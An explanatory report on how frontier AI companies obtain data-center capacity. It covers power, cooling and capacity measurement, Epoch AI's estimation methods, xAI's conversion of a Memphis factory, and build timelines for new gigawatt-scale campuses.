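# How frontier AI companies obtain data-center capacity: new campuses, converted warehouses and what they imply for compute growth

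## What an AI data center consists of and how its size is measured

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses chips specialized for training and running AI models, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use sites that draw hundreds of megawatts (MW). A few sites have passed one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, which is enough to power around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Some of these sites were built on open land, while others occupy old industrial buildings. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI filled a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, according to the newsletter Measured AI. The time it takes to bring such a site into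 use limits how fast a company can increase its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### The parts of a site

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), divides a data center into site, shell and systems. The site is the land with its grading and foundations. The shell is the structure, walls and roof. The systems are the electrical equipment, cooling, network and computers that make the shell useful.

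Electricity comes from the grid, from power plants at the site (on-site generation), or from both. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the path from the grid. A line carrying more than 100 kilovolts ends at a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage to between 11 and 33 kilovolts. Smaller transformers beside the building lower it again, to 415 volts in the United States. Engineers keep the voltage high for as long as they can because the same power then needs less current, and the loss in a cable grows with the square of the current. Each smaller transformer has a backup generator next to it, usually diesel. A generator needs about a minute to reach full output, so banks of batteries with five to ten minutes of charge supply power until then.

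Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, and in an AI data center the heat is unusually concentrated. In other data centers, a rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) commonly uses about 10 kilowatts (kW). NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), uses more than 100 kW. Air cannot carry that much heat away. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, which takes it outside. There, either chillers blow air over refrigerator coils or cooling towers evaporate some of the water. This equipment is large enough to count in a satellite photograph.

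Designers pack the chips tightly because the chips have to exchange data quickly while they work on one model. Data travels between the racks over optical fiber. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the fiber in its data center in Abilene, Texas, would go around the Earth 16 times. The loaded racks are too heavy for the raised floors of older data centers, so they have to stand on concrete slabs.

### The order of construction

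Crews clear and grade the land, pour the foundations, and put up the frame, walls and roof. Once the building is weatherproof, electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling equipment. Racks and network cables go in next. Before regular use, crews commission the data center by testing each system separately and then all of them together under simulated failures, such as the loss of the utility feed. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that full commissioning takes three to eight months. Factories can test single units before delivery, but the grid connection, generators and batteries are first connected at the site, so the final tests have to happen there.

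Much of the remaining work can overlap. While the concrete cures, a factory elsewhere can assemble complete electrical rooms and cooling units and deliver them ready to connect. This assembly no longer has to wait until the building has a roof. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving only the power equipment into a factory gets a data hall ready for computers in about 13 months instead of 16.7, mostly because the electrical and mechanical fit-out shrinks from 5.5 months to 2.5. They estimate that more thorough prefabrication saves seven to nine months. These figures come from a bottom-up model of the schedule, not from a comparison of finished sites.

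The shell has become quick to build. At Abilene, where the developer Crusoe is building the campus that OpenAI uses, each building went from factory-made wall panels to a weatherproof shell in under eight weeks. The data-center company QTS finished the steel frame of a 420 MW phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, about five months after breaking ground, and the building after about eleven months. Meta put up aluminum-framed fabric halls in New Albany, Ohio, and eight were standing by April 2026, nine months after the company announced them. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor still gives 18 to 24 months for a shell in most American markets. Part of the gap may be because "shell" can mean either a weatherproof enclosure or a delivered building.

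A site can open only when its slowest chain of work is finished, and that is often no longer the building. Switchgear and transformers may take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A grid connection can take even longer. Electrical Contractor, citing the 2026 outlook of the real-estate firm JLL, gives a national average of four years between a developer's request and the date when the utility can deliver the contracted power. Developers therefore have good reason to order equipment and apply for power before they buy any steel. Labor is harder to secure with money. Electricians account for 30 to 40% of the working hours in a data-center project, and at Abilene, which needed more than 9,000 workers at its peak, Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract them. Meta's fabric halls save time only if power, cooling and commissioning can keep up.

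### Building, converting and renting

A company that needs capacity can build on bare land (greenfield construction) or buy an existing factory or warehouse and fit it out (conversion). Conversion avoids building the foundations, frame and roof, and may provide a usable grid connection, but the company still has to install the substation, cooling plant and backup power, and commission the facility. Because new shells now go up quickly, this saving matters most when everything else is ready or can be made ready just as fast.

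The remaining option is to rent, which can take several forms. In colocation, a tenant brings its own computers and pays a monthly rate per kilowatt for space, power and cooling. A landlord may also construct a whole building to one tenant's specification. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe an intermediate form, the "warm shell", in which the landlord supplies a building with a utility connection already secured and the tenant installs the electrical and mechanical equipment. AI developers often rent the chips as well, either from a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft) or from a smaller cloud provider.

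The builder, the owner and the user of a site are often three different companies. At Abilene, Crusoe builds the site, the software company Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, now owns Colossus 1, the converted Memphis factory, but a May 2026 agreement gave Anthropic the use of all its compute, according to *Colossus 1* by the research institute Epoch AI. Adding up compute by owner would credit those chips to the wrong developer. The user is also the hardest of the three to identify from outside. Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centers lists a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and some of those names are marked as speculative.

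### From megawatts to operations per second

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware: servers, network and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators when it has no better evidence for a site. Published PUE figures are usually lower because they are annual averages, and cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

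A site's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power, since newer chips do more computation per watt. Capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips (GPUs introduced in 2022) that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts operations on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use as far as Epoch AI knows, and rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. NVIDIA's data sheet lists twice that rate, but the higher figure applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips certain zeros. Training seldom uses sparse calculations.

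A hyperscaler's campus with 1,200 MW of facility power could, for example, be filled with NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA lists a maximum design power of 227 kW per rack, with 72 GPUs per rack and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second per GPU. To account for network switches and storage outside the GPU racks, Epoch AI multiplies the racks' power by 1.14.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
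|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,200 MW ÷ 1.2 | 1,000 MW |
| Power per rack, with its share of network and storage | 227 kW × 1.14 | 259 kW |
| Racks | 1,000 MW ÷ 259 kW | about 3,860 |
| GPUs | 3,860 × 72 | about 278,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 278,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100-equivalents | 4.87 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | about 2.5 million |

The factor of 1.14 is the least certain number here, because Epoch AI based it on expert advice and the design of the older GB200 system. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* provides a rough check for that system. It specifies 1.2 MW for a unit of eight GB200 racks, or 150 kW per rack. A rack itself draws about 130 kW, so the ratio is about 1.15.

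In its marketing, NVIDIA gives a much higher figure of 40,000 chips per 100 MW, which would mean 480,000 on the same campus. The difference comes mostly from assumptions. NVIDIA assumes a PUE of 1.1, chips that answer users' requests instead of training, and software that keeps moving unused power between racks. The company acknowledges that training leaves less power unused, so the lower count is safer for a site built to train models.

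SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the previous generation of chip at 2.12 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, and at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The campus could hold about 566,000 of these chips, twice as many as in the table, but together they would provide only 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A company can therefore raise its compute considerably by replacing chips, without any additional power.

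All of these are peak rates. Thirty days at the rate in the table would give about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, but a real training run of that length would perform well under that number because chips spend some of the time waiting for data, other chips or repairs.

### How Epoch AI estimates capacity from outside

Companies rarely publish complete figures, so most independent figures for individual sites are inferred. Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The images show when land clearing begins, when roofs go on and what cooling equipment stands outside. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate IT power, Epoch multiplies that capacity by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from sources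 other than computers.

The method worked especially well for a Google building in Omaha. The images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

The model's estimates can also be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so their first estimate was 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

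Permits can provide details that images don't show. Backup generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators and any planned buildings. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover only part of it. The best evidence is a disclosed number of chips, because multiplying it by the power per chip involves less guesswork than estimating power from the cooling fans, but such disclosures are scarce. Where several kinds of evidence exist, the researchers compare them. For one building at Abilene, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW.

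Epoch AI says that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 700 MW, there is thus about an 80% chance that the true value is between 500 and 980 MW. In the two cases where the researchers obtained a true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and its other predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The researchers had tuned the model on those same reference values, however, so it is probably somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Estimates in H100-equivalents have a further source of error, because the researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

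The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis has a comparable model but sells it to companies, so outsiders cannot check it. Epoch AI's data remain the best public source for comparing sites, though they are much better for identifying large differences than small ones. In December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

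### "Capacity", "operational" and "start of construction"

The owner of the campus in the worked example could give its capacity as 1,200 MW (facility power), 1,000 MW (IT power) or about 880 MW (GPU servers only). Epoch AI believes xAI has used the last measure, calling it "compute power". The campus's average consumption would be lower than its facility power, since Epoch AI finds that large sites typically use 60 to 80% of capacity. Announcements often give only the size that a campus will have when complete. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 and a planned 1,925 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Definitions of a site also differ: Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart, with a common owner or operator, as one data center, whereas the energy consultancy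 Wood Mackenzie keeps separate records for a campus and for each facility on it, according to Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*.

"Operational" is also loosely defined. Some companies use it from the day a site first draws power and others from the day the computers run, and SemiAnalysis warns of a lag between the two. Epoch AI dates first operation from signs of electrical load or from a finished building with power and cooling in place. By default it assumes that a site reaches this point 150 days after the roof is complete, but if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it postpones the date until there is evidence of both. Claims about the same site can differ widely. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported that in January 2026 Musk announced the launch of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, as the first gigawatt-scale training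 cluster. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 239 MW of IT power that month. An error factor of 1.4 cannot explain a fourfold difference, but a site that opens in stages can be launched while most of it is unfinished.

Build times depend just as much on which start date is used. Epoch AI counts construction from visible land clearing or building work, or from the permits that document it. A developer may count from a groundbreaking ceremony, and a utility from the request for power, which may come years earlier. A converted factory has no land clearing to observe, so its build time is usually counted from a start date the company chooses. The lead time that matters for compute growth runs from the decision to add capacity to the first use of the chips, but companies seldom publish when they made that decision.

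## How xAI converted a closed factory in Memphis, 2024

Before 2024, most AI developers trained their models in a cloud partner's data centers. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The partner found the site, secured the power and paid for construction, and the developer paid to use the chips. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, had trained Grok 2 on a fairly small cluster. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’ to power* (Buntz, 2025) reports 8,000 GPUs, while *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reports around 15,000. For Grok 3, xAI wanted 100,000 in one place, but it was quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center. Musk later said that such a wait would have made losing "a certainty", according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*. The company therefore looked for an empty factory in good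 condition.

### The factory and its power supply

Electrolux's plant in southwest Memphis dated from 2013. Production stopped in June 2022, according to Phoenix Investors (2023), the real-estate company whose affiliate bought the plant in December 2023. Some accounts incorrectly give the year as 2020. The building had 785,000 square feet of floor space, ceilings up to 40 feet high, air conditioning, sprinklers, a cooling tower and 61 loading docks, on 217 acres. Phoenix advertised it for "its next manufacturer". xAI had leased it by March 2024, according to CoStar's *Home to One of the World’s Largest Supercomputers*.

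Eight other communities had competed for the project. Troy Parkes of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, told Area Development (*The Colossus of Memphis*, 2024) that only Memphis offered a plan that could meet xAI's schedule. xAI gave up public incentives, largely to move quickly and keep the project confidential.

The electricity supply was sized for a factory that made kitchen appliances. Buntz, reporting on an xAI livestream, puts it at 15 MW, while the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, counts only 8 MW from the existing substation next door (MLGW, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 H100s needed 139 MW of IT power, or about 1.4 kW per chip. The old supply could therefore have run only about 6,000 to 11,000 chips, even if none of the power went to cooling.

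### From an empty building to 200,000 chips

xAI did not hand the job to a data-center developer. It "took the project into our own hands", in the words of xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, and hired specialists for the parts. The architecture and engineering firm Gresham Smith designed the conversion. NVIDIA provided the chips and the network equipment, while two server makers, Supermicro and Dell, each supplied about half of the racks, according to technical notes by Lockwood.

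xAI installed the GPUs in four halls of about 25,000 each. A Supermicro rack holds 64 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would fill nearly 1,600 racks. Each rack has its own unit for pumping coolant, and a heat exchanger in the rear door removes the heat that the liquid-cooled plates on the chips don't. To release the heat outside the building, xAI rented what Musk's team described as a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Rented gas generators supplied most of the power.

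Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 chips, enough to fill one hall, were in place by August 11, 2024, and 100,000 by September 2, when Musk announced that the cluster was online. NVIDIA says training started 19 days after the first rack arrived, which probably means that it began on part of the cluster while crews were still filling the rest. Buntz describes the difficulty of making so many machines work together, including mismatched firmware, tangled network cables and stray bit errors, which engineers tracked down partly by unplugging cables and watching what happened.

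xAI says the second 100,000 chips took 92 days. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives dates that fit, with 100,000 chips on September 3 and 200,000 on December 4. But xAI's timeline also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, while the 122 days for the first 100,000 and the 92 for the second add up to only 214. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first announcement. Perhaps the 92 days end when the last chips were installed and the longer periods end when they were in use. The later date is safer for forecasting training compute.

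### What the 122 days count

Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives May 3, 2024, which is consistent with xAI's timeline, which starts in May. Other reasonable start and end dates give quite different numbers of days.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024: xAI has leased the factory | September 2, 2024: Musk announces the 100,000-chip cluster | at least 155 |
| April 24, 2024: crews add a road at the site | September 2, 2024 | 131 |
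| May 3, 2024: start implied by xAI's figure | September 2, 2024 | 122 |
| May 3, 2024 | May 1, 2025: the first phase runs on grid power | 363 |

The 122 days exclude the search for a site, the negotiations with the city and the landlord, and about nine days of early work on the ground. More than a quarter of the period had passed when the project became public on June 5. At that point it still needed approval from a local development board and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024).

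Permanent power is the largest omission. On November 7, 2024, two months after the cluster came online, TVA's board approved the 150 MW that xAI had requested, according to the newsletter Infrastructure Research. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) found in the utility's bills that xAI's electricity use rose in April 2025, when the company seems to have fully connected to its new substation for the first time. On May 1, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced "full operational capability" for the first phase in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). By that standard, the conversion took almost exactly a year.

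Construction was still under way when a reporter visited the site for a story published by Michigan Public (2024) on September 11. The reporter saw crews digging around the building and a stream of construction trucks. xAI postponed some of the work, including the permanent cooling. Between September 2025 and February 2026, it replaced its air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers, which temporarily reduced the site's power. Epoch AI estimates that usable IT power fell by about a fifth, from 340 to 268 MW, for part of that autumn.

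The 122 days don't include the lead time for the chips. NVIDIA's H100 was in short supply in 2024, and Hetzner reports that xAI got a head start by taking chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. xAI also got its funding just in time. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 100,000 chips and their facility at $5.3 billion.

It is also unclear whether all four halls could train one model together on September 2. Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI had not designed them to run as a single system. They could evidently work together by February 2025, when xAI reported training jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs.

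### What the old building saved

The factory came with a shell, road access and, according to xAI's *Why we chose Memphis*, zoning that already allowed the new use. MLGW lists a 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main in the street, and xAI only had to pay for an 8-inch connection to increase its gas supply. The gas main may have been the most valuable of these assets, since it fed the generators. The small substation was also useful, because MLGW planned to raise its capacity to 50 MW by August 1, 2024, for only $760,000, according to WREG.

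Most of the electrical system still had to be new. Of the 150 MW that the site received in May 2025, 142 MW came through a substation built for xAI. Data Center Dynamics reports that xAI planned to spend $24 million on the substation, while xAI gives the figure as $35 million. Zoning did not exempt the company from a power study, which MLGW and TVA require for any new load of 5 MW or more, whether the building is old or new. The old cooling tower could not have handled the heat of 100,000 GPUs, and the factory had never needed a network connecting thousands of servers.

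Conversion saved very little money. The building was about 1% of the site's total cost, and a company spending billions on chips could easily have afforded a new one. Phoenix's affiliate had paid $35 million for the factory and another 580 acres, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. That is 0.7% of Epoch AI's estimate for the first 100,000 chips and their facility. In 2026, SpaceX bought the building for $185 million, or 1.4% of the enlarged site's estimated $12.9 billion cost. The second price may partly reflect the value xAI's presence added to the property.

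The saving in time was much larger, though it depends on how fast xAI could have built a shell. Crusoe took eight weeks at Abilene, and QTS took eleven months in Iowa. If xAI had built a shell in that range and then spent the same 122 days on the fit-out, the whole project would have taken between 6 and 15 months, with the shell accounting for roughly a third to three-quarters of that. The lower figure is optimistic because it leaves out grading and foundations, and the upper figure does not account for work that could have overlapped. Even 15 months is less than the 18 to 24 that xAI was trying to avoid, so the existing building cannot explain the whole difference.

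### The limits of the building

Floor space was not a serious constraint. Gresham Smith's *Designing a Data Center to Power AI* describes a warehouse conversion for an unnamed client, in which the data halls had a density of 1,200 watts per square foot. At that density, the 340 MW that Colossus 1 eventually reached would fit into 283,000 square feet, or 36% of the factory, and it would still fit at half the density. According to the architects, the difficulty was finding room for the cooling pipes, electrical distribution and large mechanical plant on a nine-month schedule.

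There is little evidence on how much weight the factory's floor can bear. Infrastructure Research says it could carry dense server racks but gives no load rating. Supermicro describes raised floors at Colossus, with cooling pipes underneath and power overhead. Newer sites such as Abilene avoid this arrangement because of the weight of their racks. In July 2025, xAI added 30,000 newer chips in the denser GB200 configuration, so the floor evidently did not prevent an upgrade.

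Liquid cooling was easier to fit into the old building because much of the equipment was in the racks. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes the rack, rather than the room, as the unit of design. The building mainly had to provide space, power and cool water, and the 217-acre site had plenty of room outside for chillers.

Power probably limited Colossus 1 well before the building or the land did. xAI leased more than 500 acres nearby for expansion and spoke of a million GPUs. A million H100s would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, but xAI's two requests to MLGW for this site totaled 300 MW. Epoch AI now projects that the site won't grow beyond 340 MW. By March 2025 xAI had bought a warehouse elsewhere in Memphis for its next cluster.

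### How much of the speed came from conversion

The announcement changed what people in the industry thought possible. It caused "anxiety and confusion" among leaders at OpenAI and other rivals, according to The Information, and employees of a competing data-center company flew over the factory to photograph its turbines and look for clues about its cooling. The investment firm BOND used the 122 days as a proxy for data-center construction time and compared them with the 234 days it takes to build an American house. The comparison flatters xAI, which started with an existing building. Even *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) overlooks this and describes the cluster as erected "from scratch" by xAI.

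A fairer comparison is with the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes by default between a finished roof and first operation. Colossus 1 had its first 25,000 chips by August 11, 109 days after the earliest visible work. That is about six weeks faster than the default, which is impressive but a much smaller gap than the one between four months and two years. The default is not a measured average, and xAI had filled the other three halls within another three weeks. Still, much of the apparent speed comes from comparing the fit-out of an existing building with a complete construction project.

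Musk credits the existing building, and xAI could not have finished in 122 days without it. Even if the company had put up a new shell in eight weeks and fitted it out in 109 days, it would have had only its first 25,000 chips after about five and a half months. But empty factories were not rare. The property company Phoenix alone had about 75 million square feet of industrial property at the time, including another former Electrolux plant, in Minnesota, that was larger than the one in Memphis. If the building had been enough, other AI developers could have done the same.

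xAI needed money for the rented equipment as well as the chips, but money cannot explain why it was faster than Microsoft or Google, which had far more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that he had chips but no "warm shells to plug into" (quoted in Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*). The Electrolux factory was not a warm shell either, because it had only a small fraction of the power that xAI needed.

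xAI's tolerance of legal risk made a larger difference. By June 12, 2024, it had installed at least 16 gas turbines with a capacity of 105 MW and no air permits, according to a letter to Musk from the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone, Pallone (2026). Suppose that xAI had used only the grid, and that MLGW's upgrade to 50 MW arrived on time. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this would have left 36 MW for computers, enough for about 26,000 H100s. The other three-quarters of the cluster would have had to wait for the new substation in spring 2025. Shelby County did grant a permit for 15 turbines, but only in July 2025. An earlier application might have brought an earlier permit, so the delay that xAI avoided could have been shorter than this suggests.

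The effect of management is the hardest to isolate. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI installed about 200 MW of cooling at its second Memphis site in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months. This second fast project makes it unlikely that the first was fast by luck. But xAI again started with an existing warehouse and relied on gas turbines, and the ready-made building could account for most or all of the nine-month difference.

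## New campuses on open land, 2024 to 2026

While xAI was filling its Memphis factory, larger companies were already clearing land for campuses several times as powerful. According to a list of record holders that Epoch AI compiled in June 2026, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center from September 2024 until June 2025, when Amazon opened a campus in Indiana with the computing capacity of 300,000 H100s. For about a year after that, every record holder was also a new campus.

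### The campuses and their users

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, serves Anthropic. It covers 1,200 acres of former farmland, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). The campus uses Amazon's own Trainium2 AI chips, and the head of Amazon's cloud division said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of them were running there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now counts 18 operating buildings with 1,037 MW of IT power.

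The Abilene campus, which Crusoe builds for Oracle and OpenAI, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. It has eight buildings of 103 MW each. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of them, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened on November 1, bringing the total to 824 MW. Building 8 looked about as finished in March as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would also open seven months later. But Epoch AI's timeline has Building 3 opening in late May, almost eight months after September. Using that interval would move the last opening to mid-November.

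Microsoft uses a design it calls Fairwater for its AI campuses in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. QTS built the Georgia site and Microsoft is the tenant, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Microsoft probably shares both campuses with OpenAI.

Meta builds campuses for its own models. Its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, combines conventional buildings, colocation space and tents along the full length of a business park. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the campus's first phase as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models. Meta's next campus, Hyperion, in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, has several finished buildings but no computers in operation.

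| Campus | Land clearing began | First operation | 1 GW of facility power | IT power, end of November 2026 | Planned final IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | not on current plans | 636 MW | 636 MW |
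| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | between February 2027 and May 2028 (forecast) | 369 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 | July 2027 (forecast) | 676 MW | 1,022 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | end of 2028 (forecast) | end of 2028 (forecast) | 0 MW | 2,064 MW (2029) |

The dates and IT power are Epoch AI's estimates. The gigawatt dates are calculated from these estimates using a peak PUE of 1.2, except at Abilene, where each building has about 147 MW of facility power. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026 and 1 GW of IT power in October.

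At the end of November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta second to fifth in the world by IT power, behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 1,246 MW. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents against 818,000, because its NVIDIA chips do more computation per watt than New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips.

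Google is missing from the top of this ranking because it spreads its capacity over many sites. When SemiAnalysis groups neighboring campuses together, Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, come first, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus cluster exceeds 1 GW, about half of it for AI.

### How long the first gigawatt takes

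In November 2025, Epoch AI published a study of build times that tracks each campus from the start of construction, through first operation, to the date when facility power reaches 1 GW. The time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. An Epoch AI newsletter (2025) summarized the main finding as "Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less".

The study's times to reach a gigawatt were forecasts, because none of its sites had yet done so. The shortest, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which started from an existing warehouse. Of the campuses in the table, only New Carlisle and Abilene have since reached a gigawatt. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29. Hyperion would take four years, longer than any of the study's forecasts.

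Campuses begin operating much sooner. New Carlisle and Abilene both did so about 16 months after land clearing began. The Fairwater sites took about 30 months in Georgia and 33 in Wisconsin.

Some of the slower figures include time before the site was intended for frontier AI. According to the real-estate news site GlobeSt, Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta repurposed it for frontier AI only in early 2025. Epoch AI measures the site's build time from April 2022, when crews cleared the land for the two oldest buildings it counts. The five years from then until the site is forecast to reach one gigawatt are therefore a poor measure of how fast Meta can build an AI campus. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in January 2025.

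Companies and journalists often count construction time from a later point than the first land clearing. DataCenterNews says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024, seven months after the first clearing, and that the first seven buildings were running seven months after that. Epoch AI says they opened in June 2025. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates the start of "vertical construction" at Abilene to September 2024 as well. By that count, the first building there took a year instead of 16 months. Completion dates also depend on what is counted. Amazon described New Carlisle as fully operational in October 2025, when it had seven of 30 planned buildings.

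Evidence from the Abilene campus only modestly supports Cleanview's comparison of OpenAI with its competitors. The campus took as long as New Carlisle to begin operating and about four months longer to reach a gigawatt.

Four buildings at these campuses took longer to go from a finished roof to first operation than the 150 days Epoch AI assumes by default. At New Carlisle, Building 16 had a roof by late September 2025 and opened about 180 days later, while Building 11 took about 230 days. Building 4 at Abilene took about 240 days. Building 4 at Fairwater Atlanta was still missing part of its roof in October 2025 and opened eight months later. These intervals are inexact because satellite images can be months apart. Epoch AI added four months to its default for the two newest buildings at New Carlisle.

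Forecasts that use the default will therefore tend to be too early. The longer intervals also make the Memphis conversion look faster. xAI had about 139 MW of IT power in use there 131 days after the first visible work. Building 4 at Abilene, with 103 MW, took almost twice as long after its roof was on, even though crews had probably done some of the fit-out before then.

### Which forecasts of late 2025 held

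When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it predicted when several campuses would open or reach a gigawatt. Its forecasts for individual buildings were fairly accurate. It expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and Microsoft announced that the site was operational on April 16. Microsoft's own target had been early 2026, according to Construction Digital's *Microsoft’s AI Megasite*. New Carlisle reached 1 GW of facility power in March instead of January as predicted, and Abilene in November instead of July.

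Epoch AI had expected Fairwater Atlanta to have roughly 1 GW of facility power by March 2026. Its last two buildings opened in June, and the site now has 636 MW of IT power, which corresponds to 760 to 890 MW of facility power, depending on the PUE. A three-month delay cannot explain the shortfall, so the earlier estimate of the site's size was probably too high. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will rent them.

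The longer-range forecasts slipped further. Epoch AI had expected Microsoft to complete the Wisconsin campus in September 2027, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives May 2028. By May 2026, Microsoft had regraded much of the site for a new nine-building layout, and Epoch AI allows two years for construction. The forecast for Hyperion's first phase has moved from January to December 2028. The forecast for Prometheus's first gigawatt has slipped the most, from May 2026 to July 2027.

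Meta has already put up many of the buildings affected by these last two delays. At Hyperion, the first two had finished roofs by April 2026, and by September three looked complete from above. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still dates first operation to the end of 2028, because the utility Entergy expects to finish two gas plants beside the campus then. That would be 32 months after the first two buildings had roofs. The date is cautious, since Meta might find temporary power and start some of the buildings earlier.

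The company expected to use a campus can also change before construction is finished. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had started, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed Microsoft as the expansion's user and expected the first computers there to run in September 2027. The compute still gets built, but a forecast that counted it as OpenAI's would be wrong.

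### Meta's tents

At Prometheus, Meta tried to shorten the shell stage by using fabric-covered tents instead of buying an old building. Meta calls the tents "rapid deployment structures", according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. They use factory-made power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). Meta chose them over a design it had refined for a decade, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

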